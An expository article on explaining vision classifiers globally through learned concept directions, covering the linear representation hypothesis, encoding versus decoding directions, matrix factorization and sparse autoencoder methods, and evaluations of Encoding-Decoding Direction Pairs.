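# Explaining a vision classifier's overall behaviour through learned concept directions

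## What a concept-level summary of a vision classifier is

A vision classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as *police van*, *espresso* or *zebra*. A concept-level summary describes how the network behaves over a whole dataset in terms of visual properties that people have words for, such as wheels, foam, stripes or a watermark in the corner of a scan. These properties, called concepts, can be objects, parts, textures, whole scenes or artifacts from capturing or storing the image. For each class, the summary lists the concepts that raise or lower the class's score and quantifies each effect.

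Researchers in the field usually test their methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues grouped images from its espresso class by the concepts that mattered most to each prediction. The five groups were bubbles and foam, latte art, transparent cups of black liquid, the handle of the cup, and the coffee in the cup, which seemed to be the main one. The handle is an unreliable cue because many cups with handles hold tea, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whether some correct answers depend on the cup. The same problem is more serious in medicine. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) list band-aids, rulers and skin-marker ink among the artifacts in ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs for cancer detection, and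 a classifier can learn to use any of them as a cue.

### From an image to a class score

A vision classifier passes an image, such as a photograph of a police van, through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. A layer near the end produces a grid of numbers that still follows the layout of the picture. In one network adapted in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), this grid has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each. The 1,024 numbers at one position form a patch embedding, a vector that represents one region of the image, perhaps a wheel or a stretch of road.

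Two steps remain. The network averages the 196 patch embeddings into a single pooled embedding, and then compares this average with a class vector, the list of 1,024 final-layer weights that belongs to one class. Writing x₁, …, x₁₉₆ for the patch embeddings and v for the police-van class vector, and leaving out a constant, the class's score is

logit = v · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₉₆) / 196.

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each class has its own logit, and a final softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

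The formula only multiplies and adds, so scoring each patch first and averaging afterwards gives the same logit. Each patch therefore contributes a definite share of the logit, and Zhou and colleagues drew these shares as a heatmap over the image. They trained their network on class labels alone, yet boxes drawn around the hot regions missed the object in 37.1% of test images (allowing five guesses), compared with 34.2% for an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes. The patch embeddings evidently keep a good deal of information about what is where.

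Some classifiers have several more layers between the grid and the logits. Their logits are not plain averages of patch scores, so the arithmetic in this section holds only approximately for them.

### Explaining one prediction and explaining a model

A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction for one image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, pointed out that we can conclude little about the model from it. If the ears are highlighted more strongly in one cat picture than in another, that doesn't show how much ears matter for the class *cat*. To judge that, somebody has to look through the pictures one by one and form an impression.

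Their experiment suggests that such impressions can be poor. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to learn how much each one relied on the photograph and how much on the word. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated the importance of both. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study covered only two heatmap methods and three classes. Still, the caption occupied its own strip of the image, so the question was about location, which heatmaps ought to show well.

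Questions about what the network responds to are even harder to answer. A bright patch over a van's wheel could mean that the network responds to round shapes, black rubber, chrome or the road just below. Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe this as the gap between *where* and *what*, and concepts are an attempt to supply the *what*.

A global explanation covers either a whole class or a whole model. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) stress that most global methods for image models explain one class at a time, with a separate set of concepts for each. Their method learns one set for the entire dataset, so a concept such as "bird chest" can appear under both *house finch* and *junco*. Comparing classes, or finding a watermark that affects twenty of them, requires this shared set of concepts.

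### Concepts as directions

Individual entries of a patch embedding rarely correspond to individual concepts; the same entry may be large for both dog faces and car doors. Most work in the area therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current form to a 2022 statement: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." On this view, the network has a direction for *wheel*, which is a vector with 1,024 entries. The more strongly a patch shows a wheel, the further its embedding lies along that vector. The embedding of a patch with a wheel on asphalt is roughly a multiple of the wheel direction plus a multiple of the asphalt direction plus whatever else is there, and these multiples are the concept factors.

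A 1,024-dimensional space can hold at most 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If each patch uses only a few of these directions, they interfere little with one another. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to DINOv2, a widely used vision network that learned from unlabelled images. They learned 32,000 directions for its 768-dimensional patch embeddings and rebuilt each embedding from at most eight of them, which accounted for more than 88% of the variation.

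The fit is good but incomplete. The same researchers found the learned directions more bunched together than the hypothesis predicts, and they suspect that concepts in DINOv2 are bounded regions around typical examples ("a rabbit among animals") rather than directions that extend indefinitely. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples from language models, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. They conclude that the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, and that the weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. A testable claim has to be about a particular concept in a particular layer of a particular model, on stated data.

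How the concept is defined also affects the result. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where a linear readout distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Separating two groups of images is also different from finding a direction between them. A flat boundary may divide pictures of three objects from pictures of two even if no single vector, added to a "two" embedding, reliably gives a "three". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes the two for this reason. For concept summaries, it seems fair to treat directions as a useful approximation that needs checking in each case.

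### Why reading and writing need two directions

If a network writes a concept along a direction s, reading the concept back generally requires a different direction. Researchers understood the reason in brain imaging before they applied it to neural networks.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. This subtraction gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal, so a surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place.

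Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried the example over to networks. Write an embedding as x = αs + βd. Here s is the signal direction, α is the concept factor, and d is a distractor: anything else that varies in the embedding, including other concepts. Take

s = (1, 0), d = (1, 1), α = 2, β = 3, so that x = 2s + 3d = (5, 3).

Reading x along s gives s · x = 5, which mixes the concept with the distractor. A correct filter w must satisfy w · d = 0, which removes the distractor, and w · s = 1, which preserves the concept's true size. The only solution is w = (1, −1), which gives w · x = 5 − 3 = 2.

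The distractor makes this filter point 45 degrees away from s. If d were (2, 1), the filter would be (1, −2), although the network would still encode the concept along (1, 0). The filter and the signal point in the same direction only if the distractor is at right angles to the signal.

Suppose we try to write the concept into x by adding the filter w. This gives (6, 2), which is 4s + 2d, so the concept factor rises from 2 to 4 and the distractor factor falls from 3 to 2. Adding s instead gives (6, 3), which is 3s + 3d, so the concept factor rises by one and the distractor factor stays at 3. An experiment meant to vary only the concept should therefore add s, not w.

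Each concept has an encoding direction, along which the network writes it, and a decoding direction, which reads it out. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use the decoding direction, with a threshold, to detect which patches contain the concept, and the encoding direction to test how the prediction responds when the concept varies. Given a good decoding direction, one can estimate the encoding direction by measuring how each entry of the embedding changes with the decoded value across many patches. If the distractor varies independently of the concept, its effect averages out and the encoding direction s remains.

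The difference also appears in real classifiers. Pahde and colleagues stamped a printed date onto some melanoma images, then measured the concept's true direction by comparing embeddings of the same picture with and without the stamp. They also altered images in a hand X-ray dataset and a synthetic bird dataset. On all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a linear classifier's weights separated images with the concept from images without it better than an estimate of the signal direction did, but the estimate was closer to the true direction.

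### Presence, decodability and reliance

Police vans stand on roads, so the example of asphalt helps separate three easily confused questions: whether the picture contains asphalt, whether one can read "asphalt" from the classifier's activations, and whether the police-van score depends on it.

A person can tell whether asphalt is present by looking at the image. Showing that it is decodable requires a detector that can recognise it from the patch embeddings. The classifier relies on the asphalt if changing only the asphalt would change the score.

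The two-dimensional example shows that a concept can be decodable from an embedding without the classifier relying on it. Let s be the asphalt direction and (5, 3) the pooled embedding of one image. If the police-van class vector is (0, 1), the logit is 3. Adding one unit of asphalt changes the embedding to (6, 3). The filter's output correctly rises from 2 to 3, but the logit stays at 3. With the class vector (1, −1), the same change would raise the logit by 1. For classifiers that go straight from pooling to logits, one unit of a concept changes the logit by v · s, the class vector times the encoding direction. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result that a readout may recover a property from a representation even if no intervention on that property affects the classifier's output.

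*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) studied Inception-V3, a standard ImageNet classifier. The paper describes asphalt as present in almost every police-van image, yet asphalt seemed unimportant for the class, while the "Police" lettering seemed to matter. However, the paper measured importance with a sensitivity score and did not change the road in the images and run the network again.

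A concept can also be decodable when it isn't visible in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that a linear readout can recover an object's usual colour from greyscale images, presumably because the network associates that colour with the kind of object. A detector firing on a patch is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the concept is present there.

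A failed readout also proves little, because a nonlinear readout may succeed where a linear one fails. In brains too, information can be available without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. The paper proposes removing or changing the information to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) likewise treats intervention as a stronger test than any linear readout.

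### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

The modern line of work starts with the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues. An analyst picks a concept, such as *striped*, and collects example pictures; 30 were enough in some cases. A linear classifier learns to tell their activations from those of random pictures, and the vector at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. In the terms used above, this is a decoding direction, a weakness that Pahde's group later targeted. The method's score, TCAV, measures how consistently a step along this vector raises a class's logit. Stripes proved important for zebras and red for fire engines. A more worrying result was that the concept *female* was highly relevant to the class *apron*.

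All of this depends on the analyst thinking of the right concept. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove that limit with a method called ACE. It cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, passes the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. It then discards outliers and scores each remaining group with TCAV. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Few analysts would probably have listed jerseys beforehand, but when the researchers inspected 50 training images, they found a jersey in 48.

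The discovered groups were coherent. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six pictures, they were right 99% of the time for these groups and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on how to describe the groups. On average, only 56% of participants described a group with its most common word or a synonym.

Later methods replaced the grouping step with non-negative matrix factorization, sparse autoencoders or jointly learned pairs of directions. Several also dropped the restriction to one class at a time. The task as a whole now has a fairly settled order:

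1. Run a dataset through the network, collect the patch embeddings and learn a set of concept directions from them.
2. Name each direction by looking at the patches that score highest on it, or by comparing its detector with labelled images.
3. Measure how much each concept affects each class.
4. Combine these measurements across images, keeping apart groups of images that reach the same class by different routes.
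5. Search the result for concepts that should not matter to the task, such as a watermark.
6. Confirm each suspicion by changing the concept in the representation and recording what happens to the output. If the reliance is real and unwanted, correct the model.
7. Check the summary itself, both against the network's actual computations and with the people who are supposed to learn something from it.

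## Learning concept directions from a network's activations

Before running an algorithm, an analyst chooses which layer to read, whether to cut the images into pieces, whether to treat each class separately, and how many directions to look for. These choices partly determine which concepts the algorithm finds, so two summaries of the same network can differ even before anyone measures how much each concept matters.

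### Choosing the activations

Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later layers to objects and their parts, so a summary meant for people usually draws on a late layer. ICE, the method Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) present in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, uses the last grid of patch embeddings because only the averaging step and the class vectors follow it. A given step along a concept direction therefore changes a logit by the same amount in every image. With an earlier layer, the effect differs between images, and the analyst has to use an average.

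*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, describes a drawback of using the last layer. A classifier has to bring the images of each class together by its final layer, and in doing so it blends concepts that were distinct in earlier layers. A direction learned from the last layer may therefore mix several concepts, so that people looking at its examples can't tell what it stands for.

The next decision is whether to keep image regions separate. The simplest option is to average each whole image into one pooled embedding, as Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) did in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*. Averaging loses the location of everything in the image and makes it hard to distinguish things that nearly always appear together, such as a van and the road beneath it. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) instead keeps every position,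 stacking the patch embeddings of all the images into one matrix with n · h · w rows for n images of h × w positions each. ICE does the same.

CRAFT cuts crops out of each image, enlarges each one to the full input size, runs it through the network and averages the result. The older ACE method used irregular segments and filled the space around them with a fixed value, which can create artifacts. Enlarged crops are safer because most modern classifiers were trained on crops. However, each crop needs its own pass through the network. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) takes 16 crops from each image, so 100 images require 1,600 passes.

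In the position-by-position approach, shuffling the rows of the stacked matrix doesn't affect the factorization, so position can matter only to the extent that it changes the embeddings. Fel and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they also object that the approach treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

ICE and CRAFT both learn a separate set of concepts for each class. Within one class, the directions that recur most often tend to correspond to parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes, mouth and ears, and a few dozen directions are enough. CRAFT selects images by the class the network predicted, regardless of the true label, so that the network's mistakes are included. In one example, a ResNet50 (a widely used convolutional network) classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as *shovel*. The two most influential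 concepts were dirt, which is common in shovel pictures, and ski pants, which people wear to shovel snow.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn one set of directions for the whole dataset, without class labels. Comparing classes requires a shared set like this, which has to be much larger than a set for a single class. Any technique that ranks directions by their effect on one chosen class also needs adapting.

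There is no theory for choosing the right number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 per class. A larger set reproduces the network's predictions better, but a person has to inspect each additional concept. Methods that cover all classes at once use hundreds of directions, or thousands in the case of sparse autoencoders.

### Writing activations as a product

Suppose the chosen layer supplies n embeddings with m entries each. Placed in rows, they form a matrix A of shape n × m. Most methods look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

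A ≈ UV, where U has shape n × r and V has shape r × m.

Each of the r rows of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one patch's concept factors. With 196 positions per image and 1,024 entries per position, 100 images give about 20 million numbers. A factorization with 25 concepts replaces them with about 516,000.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) minimises the squared difference between A and UV under the condition that neither U nor V contains a negative number. Take three patches with three entries each, and two directions, wheel = (2, 0, 1) and asphalt = (0, 1, 1):

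| Patch | Embedding (row of A) | Wheel factor | Asphalt factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel only | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Asphalt only | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel on asphalt | (4, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The third row is 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3), and the other rows work the same way.

Without the sign condition, many other pairs of directions would rebuild this table equally well. One such pair is the sum of the two directions, (2, 1, 2), and their difference, (2, −1, 0). The wheel patch is then half the sum plus half the difference. A direction for "wheel minus asphalt" is useless as a concept, but reconstruction error alone cannot rule it out. NMF excludes it because of the −1. In this small example, wheel and asphalt are the only non-negative pair that fits, apart from rescaling. Real data rarely have such a clear solution, but when nothing can cancel anything else, the directions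 still tend to behave like parts that add up to a whole.

To find the concepts in a new patch, NMF keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative factors that best reconstruct the patch. For the patch (2, 1, 2), these are one unit of wheel and one of asphalt. A dot product with the wheel direction would also respond to asphalt, so NMF yields an encoding direction for each concept but no matching decoding direction.

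### What the constraints do

The main decomposition methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain.

| Method | Concept factors | Directions | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and SVD | Any sign | At right angles, ordered by variance | At most m |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Chosen in advance, usually well below m |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Any sign | Chosen in advance |
| Convex NMF | Non-negative | Weighted averages of real embeddings | Chosen in advance |
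| Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative, only a few active | Any sign | Usually more than m |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same procedure after subtracting the average embedding. Neither can return both directions in the example above, because wheel and asphalt have a dot product of 1 and so aren't at right angles.

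Graziani and colleagues ran into this problem on real images. They applied SVD to pooled embeddings from Inception-V3, then re-ranked the directions for each class by multiplying each direction's activation by the gradient of the class output and comparing the result with its value on other classes. The top direction for *police van* responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. To separate such mixtures, they clustered the images with the highest values along a direction, discarded very small clusters, and used the average of each remaining cluster as a new concept vector. This gave one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. The fix worked in this case, but they had chosen SVD because its directions are at right angles to each other, and cluster averages need not be.

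ICE, short for invertible concept-based explanation, uses NMF. ACE discards outlying segments and assigns each remaining segment to a single cluster, so one cannot reconstruct the activations from its concepts. With a factorization, one can feed the reconstructed activations UV through the rest of the network to see how much the concepts leave out. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering. Clustering is also a crude factorization, in which each row of U contains a single 1, so a wheel on asphalt has to count as either wheel or asphalt. PCA preserved the predictions slightly better than NMF, and clustering preserved them worst, but NMF's concepts did best in an experiment with human participants.

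CRAFT adds recursion to separate concepts that late layers blend together. If a concept makes no sense to the analyst, the method takes the 10% of crops with the highest factors for it and runs NMF again on only those crops, using activations from an earlier layer. If that layer has not yet merged the component concepts, the new directions separate them. Repeating this step builds a hierarchy of concepts for the class. Fel and colleagues report that people found the sub-concepts more coherent. However, someone has to judge which concepts need splitting, and the effect of the earlier layer's sub-concepts on the logit varies from image to image.

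For *chain saw*, CRAFT found six concepts. Two are parts of the saw, the engine and the blade. The other four are a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

### Layers with negative activations

NMF can't represent a negative number, since sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative. If an embedding contains −0.5, the closest NMF can get is 0, and adding more concepts doesn't help.

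Many convolutional networks avoid this problem because their layers end with ReLU, max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero. This is why *Deep Feature Factorization* could apply NMF directly. Other networks use smoother functions, such as GELU or SiLU, that let some negative values through. These include most vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks for many tasks, and EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore had to leave NMF out of their tests on EfficientNet. Shifting or clipping the activations first would remove the negative values, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing may distort the activations' structure.

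Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions and keeps only the concept factors non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it for this reason and adds a penalty that keeps most factors at zero. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses ordinary NMF for convolutional ResNets and Semi-NMF for transformers.

Semi-NMF loses some of NMF's advantages. In the wheel example, it could return asphalt = (0, 1, 1) and "wheel minus asphalt" = (2, −1, 0), because one unit of each rebuilds the wheel patch exactly. Convex NMF rules this out because it requires every direction to be a weighted average of actual embeddings, and no average of the three patches has a negative entry. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) uses Convex NMF. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in Dimensionality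 Reduction* (2024) describes both variants as relaxed versions of k-means clustering.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't solve a new optimisation problem for every patch. It learns a formula that computes the concept factors z in one step, and a second formula that rebuilds the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(Pᵀ(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Qz + c.

P and Q are matrices with one column per concept, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Some versions instead keep only the K largest entries of z.

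The SAE's terms are the reverse of those used so far. Its *encoder*, P, extracts concepts from the embedding, so P's columns correspond to the decoding directions, and its *decoder*, Q, holds the encoding directions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that an SAE rebuilds an embedding as a non-negative combination of a few dictionary directions. Its sign constraints are thus much like those of Semi-NMF. It differs in the size of its dictionary, its stronger sparsity constraint, and its learned encoder. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) attributes the popularity of SAEs to the practical advantages of training by gradient descent and scaling to unseen data.

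When a dictionary has more directions than the embedding has entries, the same embedding can match more than one combination of concepts. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the embedding (1, 1) could contain the third concept alone or the first two together. Limiting each patch to one active concept would rule out the second reading, but a limit of two would allow both. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) connects SAEs to classical results on this problem, which guarantee recovery of the true concepts only if few enough concepts are active at once and the directions satisfy a condition on how they depend on one another. Nobody can check these conditions directly in a trained vision network.

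Another weakness of SAEs is their one-step encoder, which limits the concepts they can extract coherently, according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The paper's alternative uses matching pursuit, which finds the factors over several rounds. In each round, it chooses the direction that fits best, subtracts that direction's contribution, and continues with what is left.

### Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs

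All of these methods learn directions by reconstructing activations, so they will give a direction to a texture that fills half of every picture even if the classifier ignores it, and may miss a small cue that decides the class. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding a term to NMF that keeps the predictions from the reconstructed activations close to the original predictions.

Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, gave up reconstruction altogether. They searched for directions at right angles such that each patch belongs to only a few of them, with an extra term that favours directions with a strong effect on the classifier's output. Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs, the method that Doumanoglou and colleagues published in 2025, drops the right angles and learns a separate encoding direction for each concept.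 It assumes that a patch embedding has the form

x = Sα + Dβ + c.

The columns of S are the encoding directions, α holds the concept factors, Dβ is the contribution of the distractors, and c is an offset common to all patches.

**Sparse directional clustering** gives each concept i a detector yᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the decoding direction, bᵢ is a threshold, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A patch usually shows only a few of the possible concepts, so only a few detectors should respond to it. To encourage this, the method divides the detector outputs by their sum and minimises the entropy of the result. With three detectors, outputs of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give an entropy of 0.57 bits, while (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) gives the maximum of 1.58 bits.

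Outputs a hundred times smaller would score just as well on entropy, so a further term pushes the dominant output towards 1. Other terms set a minimum and a maximum number of patches per detector and keep the boundary well away from the patches on either side. These terms conflict, and weighting them by hand is laborious. The method instead sets target values for most of them and optimises the rest subject to those targets.

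In an ablation on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, removing the requirement that concept directions be at right angles to each other raised the detectors' precision (as distinct from their average precision) from 0.71 to 0.88. It also reduced the variety of concepts. Restoring that variety required two additional loss terms, and the final precision was 0.83.

**Estimating the encoding direction.** With zᵢ = wᵢ · x for the decoded value, the estimate of the encoding direction described earlier is

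ŝᵢ = cov(x, zᵢ) / var(zᵢ).

With several concepts, the independence that the formula requires does not hold, since a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree. Suppose half the patches show cars, with a car factor of 3 or 5 and a tree factor of 0 or 2, and the other half show trees, with these values swapped. Across all patches, the car factor has a variance of 3.25 and a covariance of −2.25 with the tree factor, so the formula returns the car direction minus 0.69 times the tree direction.

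The remedy is to compute the covariance and variance only over patches where the detector finds the concept. In the example, the two factors are independent among the car patches, so the estimate is exactly the car direction. This independence may not hold in real images. For example, if larger wheels come with more visible asphalt, the two will vary together even among wheel patches.

**Filter-signal orthogonality.** The estimate is only as good as the decoded values, and these are accurate only if the filter for one concept ignores the encoding directions of all the others. The method therefore penalises

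L = √ mean over i, j of ((1 − δᵢⱼ) w̄ᵢ · s̄ⱼ)².

The bars mean that both vectors have length 1, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the term doesn't penalize a concept's own pair. The filters also shouldn't respond to the distractors, but the method doesn't estimate those, so it relies on the remaining terms to prevent such responses, without a guarantee that they will.

**Uncertainty region alignment** connects the directions to the classifier's decisions, which nothing so far has done. Training can't reward a direction for supporting the right classes, because nobody knows beforehand which concept supports which class. The method is instead based on a more neutral hypothesis, that the prediction should be uncertain if the evidence about every concept is ambiguous.

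A detector is most ambiguous on its boundary, where wᵢ · x = bᵢ. The method moves each patch embedding to x′ = x − dx, a point on all the boundaries at once. There are two ways to choose dx:

- unconstrained: dx = (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b), the shortest possible move;
- constrained: dx = Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b), a move along the estimated encoding directions only.

W and Ŝ hold the filters and the estimated encoding directions as columns, b holds the thresholds, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The shifted patches X′ then pass through f⁺, the rest of the network, and training minimises

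L = −E[H(f⁺(X′))],

where H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities and E is the average over images. Minimising L makes the predictions at these ambiguous points as uncertain as possible.

The two moves differ in the earlier example, where x = (5, 3), the encoding direction is s = (1, 0), the filter is w = (1, −1) and the distractor is (1, 1). The filter gives a concept factor of 2. With a threshold of 1, the shortest move leads to (4.5, 3.5) and the constrained move to (4, 3). Both reduce the concept factor to 1, but the shortest move also raises the distractor factor from 3 to 3.5, while the constrained move leaves it at 3.

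The hypothesis is plausible but not obvious, because a classifier could well have a default class that it predicts with confidence when it finds nothing in particular. Moving each embedding only a random 10–50% of the way to the boundary also gave better results, so the training procedure doesn't quite match its rationale. Adding the unconstrained version improved precision little, leaving it at 0.83 on ResNet18 and raising it from 0.75 to 0.78 on ResNet50. Most of the precision evidently comes from the clustering. The constrained version matters more for how strongly the directions influence predictions.

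### How well the direction pairs work

The first test of the method used artificial data with a known answer. The data had three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, with directions that weren't at right angles. Each image had two patches, each showing one concept, and the pair of concepts determined the class. Concept factors ranged from 2.75 to 5 when the concept was present and from 0 to 2.25 when it was absent.

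Without labels, the method learned three detectors that matched the three concepts perfectly, and its encoding directions lined up with the true ones. The decoded factors had a root-mean-square error of 0.06 after subtracting their means. Without the orthogonality loss, the detectors were still perfect, but the error rose to 0.31 and the encoding directions became less accurate. PCA can't recover the true directions because they aren't at right angles, and NMF can't because they contain negative entries.

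The test generates its data from the method's own assumptions, so it mainly shows that the optimisation works when those assumptions hold. It also uses just eight dimensions, which makes the orthogonality loss look more important than it is in practice. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are already nearly at right angles, and on real networks the loss was low without any attempt to minimise it.

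Doumanoglou and colleagues learned directions from the last convolutional layer of five real classifiers, using the 63,000 images of the Broden dataset (or an extended version for ResNet50). They used the human annotations, which outline objects, parts and textures in these images, only for evaluation. Coverage is the share of patches that at least one detector marks. Precision is the share of a detector's marked patches that contain its concept according to the annotators. The table gives results for the unconstrained version, with seven directions for every eight entries in the embedding.

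| Network | Directions | Coverage: pairs / NMF / PCA | Precision: pairs / NMF / PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 86% / 51% / 75% | 0.83 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| VGG16 | 448 | 84% / 50% / 67% | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,792 | 90% / 64% / 68% | 0.86 / 0.60 / 0.28 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 85% / 42% / 72% | 0.78 / 0.57 / 0.16 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 85% / – / 67% | 0.76 / – / 0.28 |

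The direction pairs have a clear lead in precision everywhere except on VGG16, where NMF matches them. It is unclear why VGG16 should differ.

The coverage figures deserve less weight. The direction pairs have learned thresholds, whereas the authors set each NMF threshold so that the detector marked only its top 0.5% of patches. A looser threshold would have raised NMF's coverage and probably lowered its precision. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, gives a narrower gap on ResNet18: 0.53 for the direction pairs, 0.43 for NMF and 0.16 for PCA.

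The comparison also used NMF under unusual conditions. When there are as many directions as entries, NMF has a perfect but useless solution, in which each direction is one of the network's own channels and U is simply A. With 448 directions for 512 entries, it is close to that point. ResNet18's 512 raw channels reached a precision of 0.69 with no learning at all. ICE and CRAFT use far fewer directions and handle one class at a time, but the comparison didn't include either. The results are good evidence that direction pairs suit a large shared set of concepts better than plain NMF does, but they don't show which method explains a single class better.

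Recall is a weakness of all these methods. On ResNet18, the average detector in the direction pairs finds only 22% of the patches that contain its concept, and NMF's detectors do about as badly. Detectors trained on the annotations reached 60% at similar precision. Recall is low partly because several directions share one concept. In a run with 512 directions, merging detectors with the same label raised recall from 20% to 35% but lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.73. A single direction named *grass* may therefore cover only some of the grass the network recognises, and a summary that treats it as the whole concept will understate that concept.

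The experiments include only convolutional networks and never use more directions than the embedding has entries. They also don't compare the method with SAEs, now its most obvious competitor.

### Newer dictionaries

Later SAE research has reduced the need to choose between whole images and patches. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) train an SAE with 8,192 entries on patch embeddings and another with 2,048 entries on whole-image embeddings. They then learn a sparse, non-negative matrix that predicts the image-level concepts from the patch-level ones. The matrix links an image-level concept such as *street* to a few patch-level concepts, such as cars and a crosswalk, that can each be located in the picture.

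They checked these links against a dataset that lists the parts of 11 broad categories, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. In the better of two configurations, the learned links had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on how often two concepts occur together. The test was small, and they used the dataset's labels to choose which SAE entries to compare. Still, the method works on vision transformers, for which Doumanoglou and colleagues have no results.

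SAEs are popular, but it is uncertain whether they find better concepts than the older decompositions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Semi-NMF was competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations and that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out a shortage of complex images with known concepts, which is one obstacle to such comparisons.

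Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, move the dictionary out of the network altogether. Their method, DictXAI, writes the image itself as a sparse sum of fixed patterns dⱼ by choosing the coefficients αⱼ that minimise

½‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|,

where x is now the image and λ controls the sparsity. It then adds whatever the patterns failed to capture as one extra item, so the classifier receives exactly the original image and its prediction doesn't change.

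The patterns can be learned from data or generated by a formula. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 800 learned patterns had a mean squared error of 0.017. About 10,000 patterns generated by a formula for striped patches had a higher error, 0.032, but they are easier to interpret because each has a known position, angle and scale.

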